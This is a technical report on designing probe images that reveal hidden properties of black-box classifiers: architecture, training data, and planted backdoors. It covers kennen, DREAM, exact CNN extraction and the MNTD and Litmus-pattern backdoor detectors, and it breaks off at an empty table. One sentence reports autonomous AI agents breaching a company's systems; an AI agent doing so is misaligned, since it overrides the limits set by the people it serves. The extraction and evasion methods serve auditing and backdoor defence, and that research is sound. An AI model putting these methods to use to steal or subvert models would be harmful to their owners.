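# Optimised probe inputs: designing images that reveal hidden properties of a black-box classifier

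## What an outsider can send, see and infer

An optimised probe input is an image designed so that a classifier's output reveals a fact about the classifier. Users ordinarily submit a photograph to find out what it shows, but an outsider submits a probe to learn about the classifier itself. The outsider may want to know how many layers it has, which pictures its developer trained it on, or whether someone has planted a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes it mislabel every image bearing a certain mark. Most research on such questions belongs to adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learned systems and defences against them, though auditors and model owners also have reasons to investigate them.

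### What a classifier returns

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each stored as one number in a grey picture or three in a coloured one. The classifier combines these numbers with its weights, which are numbers its developer set during training, and computes a score for every class on a fixed list. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) describes the usual output as a list of probabilities, one per class. The class with the highest probability becomes the label.

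An operator can choose an output format that returns less than the full list of class probabilities. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a photograph 0.70 for cat, 0.25 for fox and 0.05 for dog. One interface might return all three numbers, another only the ranking (cat, fox, dog), and the most restrictive only the top label, cat. The output format matters because competent classifiers mostly agree about the label of a clear photograph. A second classifier might give the same picture 0.70 for cat, 0.10 for fox and 0.20 for dog, and someone who receives only labels could not use this image to tell the two classifiers apart. Some services also return a map of the image regions that most influenced the prediction. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025), a review of attacks that copy image classifiers, treats these maps as a separate output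 type.

### Querying without seeing inside

The target is the classifier under study. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls an attack black-box when the attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to query it. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data, the architecture (the arrangement of the layers) and the training settings. Some attacks fall between the two, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical because they use the system's normal interfaces.

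Much commercial machine learning is sold through such interfaces. Cloud platforms typically charge per query and reveal neither architecture nor weights, as Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*. Even customers who supplied the training data could be outsiders to the resulting model. In 2016 Shokri and colleagues found that customers who uploaded their data to such a platform could not download the model trained on it, and that Google's service hid all details of the training.

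The outsider sets the value of every pixel, and the image need not look like a photograph. It can also wait for one answer before choosing the next image, which, according to Zhao and colleagues, reduces the total number of queries. Its main constraints are the query budget, meaning the number of inputs it may send, and the chance that the operator monitors the traffic for suspicious patterns. In this report, a probe is an input sent to a target. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, use the word for linear classifiers fitted to a network's internal activations.

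### Predicting a property and copying a model

Outsiders query a classifier with two aims. In property inference, the outsider predicts a hidden property, a fact the operator does not disclose, such as the number of layers or the make-up of the training data. In model extraction, the outsider copies the target's behaviour or recovers its weights. *DREAM* (2023) presents a method for inferring a target's attributes and also distinguishes this goal from stealing the target's function.

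A property prediction is usually a choice from a short list of candidates, and it is right or wrong. Extraction of behaviour yields a whole second classifier, the copy, which the outsider trains on the target's answers. Accuracy is the share of test images that the copy labels correctly. Agreement, which Oliynyk and colleagues call fidelity, is the share on which copy and target give the same label, right or wrong:

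agreement = (1/N) Σ 1[copy(xᵢ) = target(xᵢ)]

The bracket equals 1 when the two labels for test image xᵢ match and 0 when they do not, and N is the number of test images. The two measures can differ. If the target and the copy each label 90 of 100 images correctly but make their mistakes on different images, they agree on only 80.

The aims also call for different queries. To tell two-layer networks from four-layer ones, the outsider needs only a few images on which the two kinds respond differently. A copy has to match the target on every kind of image that matters, and the query budgets in the attacks that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed range from below 10,000 to above a million. A copy can agree with the target on nearly every image and still have a different architecture, so its layers are poor evidence about the target's. Knowing the target's architecture doesn't reveal its weights,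 but it does let the outsider build a copy with the same architecture.

Usage of the term "property inference" varies. NIST reserves it for facts about the training data as a whole, such as the fraction of records with a sensitive attribute, and classifies discovering a model's architecture as model extraction. In this report, architecture also counts as a hidden property.

### Who has reason to ask

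In *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones*, Ateniese, Felici and colleagues (2013) trained a classifier to infer facts about other classifiers' training sets, and pointed out that a vendor could use the method to obtain a competitor's trade secrets. The largest recent allegations of copying concern language models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude and improve their own models. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* later reported over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. These attributions come from one company, and they are evidence of demand for copies, not of how effective designed images are.

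An attacker often copies a classifier to prepare for another attack. NIST notes that an attacker who knows the architecture and weights can mount stronger, white-box attacks, such as altering an image slightly so that the classifier mislabels it.

Auditors often have no better access than attackers. Companies resist giving more because they want to protect trade secrets and private data, as Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) describe in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* After autonomous OpenAI agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only external investigation, and they could not query the main model involved. How much limited access hampers an audit depends on what the auditor is trying to find out. In Goyal and colleagues' experiments, more data and computing power helped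 more than deeper access for estimating a classifier's unfairness between two groups. Deeper access was decisive when the auditor had to catch a developer who passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another.

Queries alone can reveal many flaws in a model with few inputs. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, planted one flaw in each of 24 models that predict how stroke patients will fare, and had GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, audit each model three times. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A script that the researchers wrote with the kinds of flaw in mind found all 24. Of the language model's checkable reports of problems, 60% failed a check fixed in advance, mostly because the effect was present but below the threshold. These models took 25 clinical variables, which an auditor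 can vary one or two at a time, but a small colour photograph has thousands of values, too many to try in turn.

Model owners can use probes to detect theft. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026) describes a thief who modifies a stolen model without harming its performance and puts it online behind an interface. The owner sends crafted images to the suspect service and compares the labels with those it expects from a stolen copy. The images must produce the expected labels on modified copies but not on models that other people trained independently. The owner can inspect its own model freely, and only the suspect model is a black box.

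### Changing the image instead of the weights

The outsider has thousands of pixel values to set and needs to know whether to raise or lower each one. A gradient gives this information. For each adjustable number, it contains the rate at which the loss, a measure of error, changes as that number changes. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, reduces the loss by repeatedly changing each number slightly in the direction that lowers it.

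Write f(x; w) for the output of a classifier with weights w on image x, and L for the loss. Training holds the image and its correct label y fixed and changes the weights, with η as the step size:

w ← w − η ∇_w L(f(x; w), y)

Probe design holds the weights fixed and changes the image:

x ← x − η ∇_x L(m(f(x; w)), a)

In the second line, a is the known property of a model that the outsider owns, and m is a metamodel, a classifier that predicts the property from a model's answers. The outsider averages this step over many models so that the image reveals what the models with the property have in common. The outsider also clips every pixel to the permitted range so that the image stays valid. Adjusting the metamodel along with the images is called query tuning.

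An invented example with two-pixel images shows the effect. The pixel values x₁ and x₂ run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and two models label an image "bright" when their score exceeds zero. Model P has the property and computes 3x₁ + x₂ − 2. Model Q lacks it and computes x₁ + 3x₂ − 2. When the two pixels are equal, the models give the same score, such as 1.6 at (0.9, 0.9), so no answer can distinguish them. The difference between the scores is 2x₁ − 2x₂, with gradient (2, −2), so raising x₁ and lowering x₂ increases it. Starting from (0.9, 0.9), steps of one tenth of that gradient, with values clipped at 1, lead to (1, 0.7), (1, 0.5) and then (1, 0.3). At (1, 0.3), P scores 1.3 and Q scores −0.1, so their labels differ and a single query that returns only the top label can distinguish P from Q.

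Computing these slopes requires the weights of P and Q, and an outsider can't see the target's weights. The outsider therefore practises on shadow models, which they train or own and whose properties they know. Shokri and colleagues introduced this technique for membership inference, which means determining whether a particular record was in a target's training set. They trained models to imitate the target on data they chose, so they knew which records each model had been trained on. They then trained a classifier to distinguish those records from others using the models' outputs. The same method can be used to infer a property of the whole training set. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) describes training shadow models on datasets with different proportions of some trait, querying them, joining their outputs together and training a metamodel to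 predict the proportion.

Probe design adds gradients to this recipe, all of them from the shadow models. The outsider uses the target only at the end, sending it the finished images and feeding its answers to the metamodel. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh, Augustin and colleagues, 2017), the first work to optimise such probes, used no gradients from the target. An outsider could estimate the target's gradients by querying it with many slightly altered images, as some attackers do when they craft images to fool a classifier. These estimates would not be enough for property inference, because the loss compares a prediction with the true property, which the outsider doesn't know for the target.

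This approach depends on the shadow models resembling the target. An image that distinguishes the shadow models from one another will distinguish possible targets only if those targets differ in similar ways. According to *DREAM*, the approach usually generalises poorly when the shadow models' training data come from a different domain than the target's. Shadow models also cost money, and NIST describes the original membership-inference technique as needing thousands of them.

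### How much an answer is worth

Information theory gives a common unit for comparing probes. Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about a quantity before any query. If the hidden property A takes the value a with probability p(a), its entropy in bits is

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

A yes/no property with even odds has an entropy of 1 bit, the most that a yes/no question can hold. Four equally likely architectures make 2 bits. Mutual information is the part of this uncertainty that an answer Y removes on average:

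I(A; Y) = H(A) − H(A | Y)

where H(A | Y) is the average entropy that remains once the outsider has the answer.

Suppose a yes/no property has even odds, and a probe indicates the right value 90% of the time, with errors equally likely in both directions. After either answer, the two values have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, so the remaining entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. The probe has therefore yielded about 0.53 bits, just over half of the 1 bit there was to learn. A second probe of the same quality, with errors independent of the first, adds only about 0.21 bits, for a total of 0.74. Sending the first image again adds nothing if the target always gives it the same answer.

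The even odds matter because an accuracy figure means little without knowing the rate that guessing would achieve. If nine in ten candidate models had the property, a metamodel that always predicted "yes" would be right 90% of the time without gaining any information.

The data processing inequality holds that processing cannot add information: if Z depends on A only through Y, then I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; Y). Alain and Bengio apply it to the successive layers of a network, and it also applies to output formats. A top label is a function of the class probabilities, so it cannot carry more information about the property than they do, and with ten classes it carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The inequality also limits the metamodel, which works only from the answers. If targets with and without the property give the same answers to a set of images, a larger metamodel will not help, and the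 outsider has to find different images.

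## Experiments that learn probe images to reveal a network's design

The first experiments with optimised probes used handwritten-digit classifiers, which need so little compute that researchers can train thousands of them. Oh and colleagues, who presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2018, developed methods, called kennen, to predict a network's architecture, training procedure and training data from its outputs alone.

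### A population of digit classifiers

Every network in the study classifies MNIST images, which are small greyscale pictures of the digits 0 to 9, and all the networks have the same basic structure. They begin with two to four convolutional layers, each of which slides a small square grid of weights, called the kernel, across its input and computes one number at each position. Two to four fully connected layers follow, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. A final layer produces a score for each of the ten digits.

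The researchers varied twelve properties within this skeleton. Eight describe the architecture: the activation function (the non-linear rule that turns a unit's input into its output), the kernel size, the number of convolutional layers, the number of fully connected layers, the total number of weights, and whether the classifier uses dropout, max-pooling or an ensemble. Dropout switches off random units during training, max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, and an ensemble combines several networks into one classifier. The other four describe the training: the algorithm, the batch size (the number of images per training step), the size of the training set, and the portion of MNIST it came from.

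With 1,000 random seeds for each combination of options, there are over 18 million possible networks. Oh and colleagues trained 10,000 of them, at about five minutes each, and discarded every network with less than 98% accuracy on held-out digits, which left 8,582. They then grouped networks that differed only in their seed into ensembles, which brought the population to 11,282. They drew 5,000 shadow models and 1,000 targets from this population.

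Discarding the weak networks stops a metamodel from using accuracy to predict a network's design. If networks with dropout made fewer mistakes than the others, for example, a metamodel could predict dropout by counting errors. In the final population, median accuracy was about 98.6% or 98.7% for every architecture and training algorithm. Only the size of the training set made a noticeable difference, with a median of 99.0% for networks trained on all of MNIST and 98.5% for those trained on a quarter of it.

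### Three objectives

kennen-o uses natural images and learns only the metamodel. The researchers picked n images at random from MNIST's validation set, sent them in the same order to every shadow model, and joined the answers end to end. With 100 images and ten probabilities per answer, the metamodel receives 1,000 numbers. It is a small network with two hidden layers and a separate output for each of the twelve properties, and its training solves

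min over θ of E_f [ Σₐ L( mₐ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ); θ), yₐ ) ]

Here E_f is the average over shadow models f, θ is the metamodel's weights, mₐ is its prediction of property a, and yₐ is the true value of that property in f. The loss L is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the prediction assigns to the true value, so confident mistakes give the largest loss. Kennen-o doesn't need to pass gradients through the shadow models, so it also works on classifiers that aren't neural networks.

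kennen-i drops the metamodel and learns a single image. It reuses the digit labels as a code. For max-pooling, the code is 1 for networks that have it and 0 for networks that lack it, and gradient descent changes the image until as many shadow models as possible return the digit that matches their own architecture:

min over x in [0, 1]^D of E_f [ L( f(x), yₐ ) ]

D is the number of pixels. Oh and colleagues started from a random MNIST digit, though random noise or a uniform grey square worked about as well. They ran gradient descent on the pixels for 200 epochs (passes through the shadow models), clipping the pixel values after every step. The outsider sends the finished image to the target, and the predicted digit indicates the property's value. Each property therefore needs its own image and can have at most ten values.

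An invented example with one pixel shows the mechanism. Suppose each network returns only the probability of the label 1. Models with the property return s(3x − 1) and models without it return s(x − 1), where s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. For one model of each kind, the loss and its slope are

L(x) = −½ [ ln s(3x − 1) + ln(1 − s(x − 1)) ]

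L′(x) = ½ [ s(x − 1) − 3(1 − s(3x − 1)) ]

At x = 0.2 the two answers are 0.40 and 0.31. Both are below 0.5, so both models return the label 0, and the label can't be used to distinguish them. The gap between the answers is 0.09 and the loss is 0.64. The slope is −0.74, so one step at rate 0.5 moves x to about 0.57. There the answers are 0.67 and 0.39, the gap is 0.28 and the loss is 0.45. The top labels now differ, so someone who sees only the label can tell the two kinds of model apart. With further steps, x settles near 0.89. A rate of 2 would have moved x from 0.2 to 1.69 in one step, and clipping would have reduced it to 1.

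Shadow models that share the property still differ in the other eleven properties and in their random seeds, so the objective averages over thousands of them.

kennen-io combines the other two methods. It learns n images together with the metamodel that interprets the answers:

min over x₁, …, xₙ in [0, 1]^D and θ of E_f [ Σₐ L( mₐ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ); θ), yₐ ) ]

The metamodel removes both restrictions of kennen-i, since one set of images serves all twelve properties and a property may have any number of values. The researchers first trained the metamodel on natural images for 200 epochs, because if the images and metamodel had changed at once from a random start, the metamodel would have been learning from answers that kept shifting. For another 200 epochs, they alternated every 50 epochs between changing the images and changing the metamodel. Other researchers have since used this method,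 called query tuning, to look for backdoors.

### What the learned images added

The table gives each method's percentage accuracy on the 1,000 targets. Oh and colleagues computed accuracy separately for each value of a property and averaged the results, so that common values do not inflate the figures.

| Property | Chance | kennen-o: 100 natural images, top label | kennen-i: one learned image, top label | kennen-o: 100 natural images, probabilities | kennen-io: 100 learned images, probabilities |
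|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | 25.0 | 31.2 | 43.5 | 80.6 | 88.4 |
| Dropout | 50.0 | 56.9 | 77.0 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Max-pooling | 50.0 | 58.8 | 94.8 | 94.9 | 99.5 |
| Kernel size | 50.0 | 49.9 | 88.5 | 84.6 | 97.7 |
| Convolutional layers | 33.3 | 38.9 | 54.5 | 67.1 | 80.3 |
| Fully connected layers | 33.3 | 33.7 | 41.0 | 77.3 | 80.2 |
| Number of weights | 12.5 | 19.6 | 32.3 | 41.7 | 45.2 |
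| Ensemble | 50.0 | 50.0 | 46.5 | 54.0 | 60.2 |
| Training algorithm | 33.3 | 36.1 | 45.7 | 71.8 | 79.3 |
| Batch size | 33.3 | 35.3 | 37.0 | 50.4 | 54.3 |
| Training-set size | 33.3 | 33.3 | 42.6 | 73.8 | 84.8 |
| Portion of MNIST | 14.3 | 30.7 | 29.3 | 90.0 | 95.6 |
| Average | 34.9 | 39.5 | 52.7 | 73.4 | 80.1 |

Comparing kennen-o with kennen-io at 100 images with full probabilities shows most clearly what optimisation adds, because only the images and the further training of the metamodel differ. Average accuracy rose from 73.4% with kennen-o to 80.1% with kennen-io. kennen-io also beat all 100 random draws of natural images at budgets of 1, 10 and 100 queries, so an unlucky choice of images does not explain the gain. The gain was largest for the number of convolutional layers and the kernel size, at about 13 percentage points each, and small for dropout. For max-pooling, where natural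 images already did well, the error rate fell from 5.1% to 0.5%.

Learned images made a bigger difference when the target returned only its top label. A hundred natural images then gave an average accuracy of 39.5%, barely above the 34.9% expected from guessing, while kennen-i averaged 52.7% with one learned image per property, or twelve in total. It did better than the natural images on ten of the twelve properties.

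The highest accuracy kennen-i achieved was 94.8%, for max-pooling. If the errors fall equally on networks with and without max-pooling, the single digit label provides about 0.7 of the 1 bit there is to learn. Kernel size was next, at 88.5%. Oh and colleagues conjecture that a single image works well for these two properties because both concern how a network processes neighbouring pixels. For ensembles, kennen-i did slightly worse than chance. Oh and colleagues report no test of kennen-io with top labels only, so there is no measurement of how much a hundred learned images would reveal through that output format.

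### Output format and the number of queries

With natural images, the accuracy of predicting a network's design depended mostly on the output format. A hundred full probability lists gave 73.4%, and a hundred rankings of the ten digits gave 69.7%, so an operator who replaces probabilities with rankings gains little protection. Returning only the least likely digit still gave 54.4%, well above the result for the most likely digit. Accurate networks nearly all agree on the top label, but they can disagree about which digit an image resembles least. Most of the gain from the top label to the full ranking came from adding the second most likely digit, and each place from the third on added less.

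By the data processing inequality, a ranking cannot carry more information than the probabilities behind it. Yet kennen-o predicted ensembles better from rankings (62.4%) than from probabilities (54.0%), and did slightly better on the number of weights too. The metamodel must have missed evidence in the probabilities, so its accuracy is only a lower bound on what the answers reveal.

As the number of queries increased, accuracy levelled off at around 500 natural images for kennen-o and at 1,000 learned images for kennen-io. Increasing the number of shadow models from 100 to 5,000 brought ever smaller improvements, but both methods were still improving at 5,000.

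### Targets unlike the shadow models

In the main test the shadow models and the targets came from the same population, an advantage no real outsider could count on. Oh and colleagues therefore held back some kinds of network from training. In one test, all the shadow models had two or three convolutional layers and all the targets had four. They then measured accuracy on the remaining properties and rescaled it:

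normalised accuracy = (E − C) / (R − C) × 100%

E is the accuracy on the unfamiliar targets, R is the accuracy in the main test, and C is the chance level. A score of 100% means the change did not reduce accuracy, and 0% means accuracy fell to chance.

| What the shadow models lacked | kennen-o | kennen-io |
|---|---|---|
| Four convolutional layers | 87.5 | 92.0 |
| Four layers of either type | 77.1 | 80.7 |
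| The training algorithm RMSprop | 83.0 | 88.5 |
| RMSprop and batch size 256 | 64.2 | 70.0 |
| The target's half of the data | 83.5 | 89.3 |
| Training sets above a quarter of MNIST | 81.7 | 86.8 |

The worst case combined an unfamiliar training algorithm with an unfamiliar batch size. For kennen-io, the 70.0% there corresponds to a raw accuracy of about 68%, compared with 83% for the same properties in the main test. Learned images held up better than natural ones in every row. This is a little surprising, because images fitted so closely to the shadow models might have been expected to fail first when the networks changed. Oh and colleagues leave the reason to future work.

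The mistakes suggest that the metamodel had learned something general about depth and size. It confused two layers with three, or three with four, more often than two with four, and its errors on batch size and number of weights were also more common between neighbouring values. This pattern would be unexpected if the metamodel relied on accidental quirks of individual networks. In a two-dimensional plot of the outputs of 1,000 targets, networks with and without max-pooling formed clearer groups under learned images than under natural ones.

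All these targets were still MNIST classifiers with the same basic architecture, so the tests cover only cases where an outsider's list of design options is incomplete. An outsider who has guessed the wrong kind of network or the wrong training data faces a harder problem.

### From digits to photographs

Oh and colleagues also tested larger networks, without learned images. They took 19 publicly available classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and tried to predict which of five architecture families a network belonged to: SqueezeNet, VGG, VGG with batch normalisation, ResNet or DenseNet. In each round they held out one network from every family as a target and trained the metamodel on the other fourteen. The metamodel was right 90.4% of the time with 100 photographs and 94.8% with 1,000, against a chance level of 20%.

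The researchers used kennen-o here and left out kennen-i and kennen-io because of the computing they would need, so optimised probes went untested at this scale. The computing required may not be the only obstacle. A colour image of the usual ImageNet size, 224 by 224 pixels, has about 150,000 adjustable values, and an image learned from only fourteen shadow models could easily come to depend on their individual quirks.

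The ImageNet test did show how much a correct prediction of the family helps an attacker. The researchers altered photographs almost invisibly to make a target mislabel them. The targets mislabelled 82.2% of the pictures when the researchers designed the alterations against several families at once, 85.7% when they used the predicted family, and 86.2% when they knew the family for certain. A white-box attack, which uses the target's own gradients, reached 100%, so knowing the family closed about a fifth of the gap.

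### When the target's training data are unknown

Oh and colleagues trained their shadow models on the same collection of digits as the targets, but an outsider rarely knows what data a commercial classifier learned from. *DREAM* tests how much this matters by training kennen's shadow models on cartoons and applying the metamodel to three targets with the same architecture, one trained on cartoons, one on photographs and one on sketches. Accuracy was about 80% for the target trained on cartoons and about 40% for the other two.

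The nine properties in *DREAM* have between two and four values each, and guessing would be right 39.8% of the time on average, so a score of 40% is almost no better than guessing. Three targets with one architecture are a small sample, but a drop from 80% to the guessing rate is hard to attribute to chance. An outsider who later learned the right dataset would have to retrain all the shadow models.

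The remedy in *DREAM* relies on commercial classifiers usually disclosing the classes they can return. An outsider can therefore collect several datasets that show those classes in different styles, called domains, and train shadow models on each. They send every shadow model the same batch of images, with equal numbers from each domain. A network trained on sketches and one trained on photographs will answer differently even if they have the same architecture, so the method has to remove the domain's effect on the answers while keeping the architecture's.

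It does this with a generative adversarial network, a set of networks that train against one another. A generator G converts the answers Oⁱ of a shadow model from domain i into a shorter list of numbers. Each domain also has a discriminator Dᵢ, which estimates the probability that such a list came from its own domain. The two train on

min over G, max over Dᵢ of E[ log Dᵢ(G(Oⁱ)) ] + Σ_{j≠i} E[ log(1 − Dᵢ(G(Oʲ))) ]

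Suppose the two domains are photographs and cartoons. The photograph discriminator learns to give high values to lists from photograph networks and low values to lists from cartoon networks, while the generator learns to make the two kinds indistinguishable. The cartoon discriminator is trained the same way with the domains swapped. Another classifier predicts the properties from the generator's output, and its cross-entropy loss, multiplied by an adjustable constant λ, is added to the objective. Without this term, the generator could make the lists indistinguishable by returning the same one for every network, which would remove information about the architecture as well as the domain.

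In the reported experiments, *DREAM* outperformed the comparison methods on targets from domains that no shadow model was trained on. However, when it removes the traces of a domain, it is likely to also remove any evidence about the architecture that appears only in that domain. The improvement comes entirely from how *DREAM* processes the target's outputs. Its queries are ordinary images from the datasets, so the results don't show whether learned images would still work in a new domain. An outsider could test this with the kennen-io objective by averaging the loss over shadow models from several domains and using gradient descent to find images that work in all of them.

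### Images made to fool, used to identify

Another method uses gradient-made images to identify larger networks. In *Stealing the Invisible*, Shukla, Alam and colleagues (2024) adapted 27 pre-trained networks to CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The networks included several of the families in the ImageNet test and two vision transformers, a newer type of architecture. The researchers then used the gradients of one network, ResNet-18, to alter 1,000 photographs so that it would mislabel them. Such adversarial images often fool other networks too, but different networks may give them different wrong labels, so the pattern of wrong labels can help identify a network.

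Networks with the same architecture also give different outputs when trained separately. Shukla and colleagues trained ten networks of each architecture and found that the top labels varied too much among them to be reliable, so they used the five highest probabilities. A good image produces outputs that differ widely between architectures but little within one. One altered photograph clearly separated ResNet-18 from AlexNet and VGG-11 but did not separate those two from each other. The outsider therefore needs several images, compares the target's output for each with stored templates, and takes a majority vote.

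The researchers also timed the target's responses and used the times to shorten the list of candidates before comparing labels. Together, the two steps identified the architecture 88.8% of the time with fewer than 20 queries, while a random guess among the 27 candidates would be right less than 4% of the time. These networks are far larger than the digit classifiers, but the timing accounts for part of the accuracy. The outsider also had data from the same distribution as the target's, and kennen predicted poorly in *DREAM* without such data. The researchers used the gradients to fool ResNet-18. Optimising the images to separate the architectures instead, as kennen-io does, might reduce the number of images needed.

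Timing is one of several sources of evidence besides a classifier's answers. *Turning Black Box into White Box* (2026) defines architecture inference as choosing from a known list of architectures using side information, such as a published plot of the training loss or measurements of power consumption. *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?* (2023) tries to infer from adversarial images the architecture, kernel size, activation function and share of zero weights of the network that an attacker used to generate them. It considers 135 combinations of these properties. Anyone who intercepts an outsider's probes might try to infer the same properties of the shadow models used to generate them.

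### Selecting queries for language models

Recent work on generative models keeps the shadow models and the metamodel but selects its queries from an existing pool. Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, fine-tuned a small language model 100 times on questions and answers from Yahoo. Half of the models had material on politics and government in their training sets, and the task was to identify those models. Five questions about politics separated the two groups well. Five questions on topics that appeared in none of the training sets did much worse, though still better than chance on average. The questions about politics did better regardless of the number of queries or labelled models.

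An outsider who doesn't know which topics matter can estimate which ones do from the labelled models. Helm and colleagues measured the distance between each pair of models' responses to every query in a trial set, and put the results in a table with one row per query. They then used singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main patterns in a table, to find which queries brought out the main differences between the models. In three auditing tasks, the queries identified as informative by this procedure did better than those identified as uninformative, as also happened when the two sets were chosen with full knowledge of the task.

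They also derived a bound on the risk of a useless set of queries. Suppose the models differ in r independent respects and a random query has probability ρₗ of being blind to respect l. With m random queries, the probability that even the best classifier of the answers does no better than chance is at most

Σₗ ρₗᵐ + γ(n)

where γ(n) shrinks towards zero as the number n of labelled models grows. If there is one respect and half of all queries are blind to it, ten queries bring the first term down to about 0.001. The formula gives one reason to choose queries well, since a lower ρ makes every query count for more. It also shows why random queries can be good enough when most of them carry some signal, as natural digits did for kennen-o with full probabilities.

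### Exact recovery without shadow models

An outsider can also dispense with shadow models and determine the architecture from the target's answers by calculation. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, did this for convolutional networks with the activation function ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Such a network is made of linear pieces, and its output has a kink wherever the input to one of its units crosses zero. A second difference detects the kink:

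H(x; δ) = F(x + δ) + F(x − δ) − 2F(x)

The one-pixel network F(x) = max(0, 2x − 1) has a kink at x = 0.5. With δ = 0.1, H is 0.2 at the kink and 0 at x = 0.8, where the function is straight. For a full image, the outsider finds an input that lies on a kink, changes it slightly in many directions and solves the resulting equations. In the simplest case, the solution gives the weights that connect the input pixels to one unit, up to a common factor.

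Liu and colleagues found that the positions of the non-zero weights in this list reveal the architecture. A unit in the first convolutional layer depends only on the square patch of pixels that its kernel covers, so a 5 × 5 block of non-zero weights means a kernel of size 5. The distances between the blocks of different units reveal the stride, the number of pixels the kernel moves at each step. Blocks cut off at the edge of the image show that the network surrounds its input with zeros. Max-pooling produces a second kind of kink, at inputs where two values tie for the largest in their pooling window, and the non-zero weights there cover two patches. After recovering a layer, the outsider repeats the procedure on the next.

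The method recovered the exact architecture of every network tested, whether the target returned raw scores or only its top label. When the target returns only its top label, the search concentrates on inputs where two classes tie. One test network had three convolutional layers with deliberately different kernel sizes, strides, padding and pooling, and the method identified all of these settings.

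The method requires many queries and strong assumptions about access. Recovering the architecture of a network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer took about 214,000 queries with raw scores, roughly two thousand times the 100 that kennen-io used. Recovering the weights as well takes about 1.5 million queries in total, including those used to find the architecture. The attacker must be able to submit any real number as a pixel value, and the target must compute with 64-bit precision. An ordinary image file stores only 256 levels per colour, which is too coarse to locate a kink precisely.

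Under those assumptions, the outsider does not need to guess the target's training data, the condition on which kennen failed in *DREAM*. The recovered architecture covers layers, kernels, padding and pooling, but not the training algorithm or the batch size, which kennen-io predicted with 79.3% and 54.3% accuracy on the digit classifiers.

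## Experiments on hidden backdoors, training data and accuracy

Query tuning should work for any property that an outsider can give to some shadow models and not others. Researchers have used it, or close variants, to detect backdoors, test whether an image was in the training set, and predict a network's accuracy. In the last two cases, probes optimised without constraints overfitted to the shadow models, so the researchers had to constrain the probes.

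### Backdoors

A backdoored classifier is accurate on ordinary images, so testing it on them doesn't reveal the backdoor. An attacker typically plants a backdoor by adding a small mark, the trigger, to some of the training images and changing their labels to a class the attacker chooses. A customer who downloads the network or pays to query it knows neither the trigger nor the class.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, built a detector, MNTD, that needs only the target's class probabilities. The outsider here is a defender with a small set of clean images, 2% of the benchmark's training data, while the attacker has 50%. With these images the defender trains 2,048 clean shadow models and 2,048 backdoored ones. Since the defender can't know which trigger the attacker chose, each backdoored shadow model gets a random one:

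x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·((1 − α)t + αx), y′ = y_t

The mask m is 1 on the pixels the trigger covers and 0 elsewhere, t is the trigger's pattern, α is its transparency, and y_t is the label the attacker wants. If a covered pixel has the value 0.2 and the trigger's value there is 1, an opaque trigger (α = 0) changes the pixel to 1, and a faint one (α = 0.9) changes it to 0.28. About four fifths of the triggers were squares two to five pixels wide, and the rest covered the whole image faintly.

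The training then follows kennen-io, with ten images that start as random noise and a metamodel that scores how likely a network is to contain a backdoor. Xu and colleagues measured detection by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored network scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one (50% for guessing).

The average AUC was 97% over nine tests on images, speech, electricity use and film reviews. On MNIST it was above 99%, and on CIFAR-10 it was 92% for small triggers and 95% for faint ones that covered the image. The AUC was lowest on the film reviews, at 89%, and that test wasn't fully black-box. Gradient descent can't adjust words, so the defender tuned the vectors that represent words inside the network and fed those in directly.

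The detector worked even when the shadow models were poor classifiers. On CIFAR-10, they labelled 39% of test images correctly, compared with 61% for the clean target models. However, some of the shadow models had to contain backdoors. When the researchers trained the detector only on clean shadow models, it failed on several tasks and sometimes did no better than guessing.

### How much the tuned images contributed

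In an appendix, Xu and colleagues compared the detector with a version that kept its initial random images and trained only the metamodel. Without tuning the images, the AUC fell by up to 30%, though random images still worked fairly well on some tasks.

A second version of the detector, built for another purpose, gives stronger evidence. The researchers gave the metamodel random weights, kept them fixed, and tuned only the ten queries. The average AUC was still 96%. Gradient descent can therefore shape the queries so that even a metamodel with random weights separates clean networks from backdoored ones.

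In *Universal Litmus Patterns*, Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019) compared optimised images with random noise more directly. Their objective resembles MNTD's but adds a penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth images. They also applied dropout to the shadow models so that the images would not depend on the details of particular networks. They trained about 2,000 networks for most datasets and tested only on triggers absent from the training networks. The table gives the AUC for one and for ten images.

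| Target networks | 1 noise image | 10 noise images | 1 learned image | 10 learned images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
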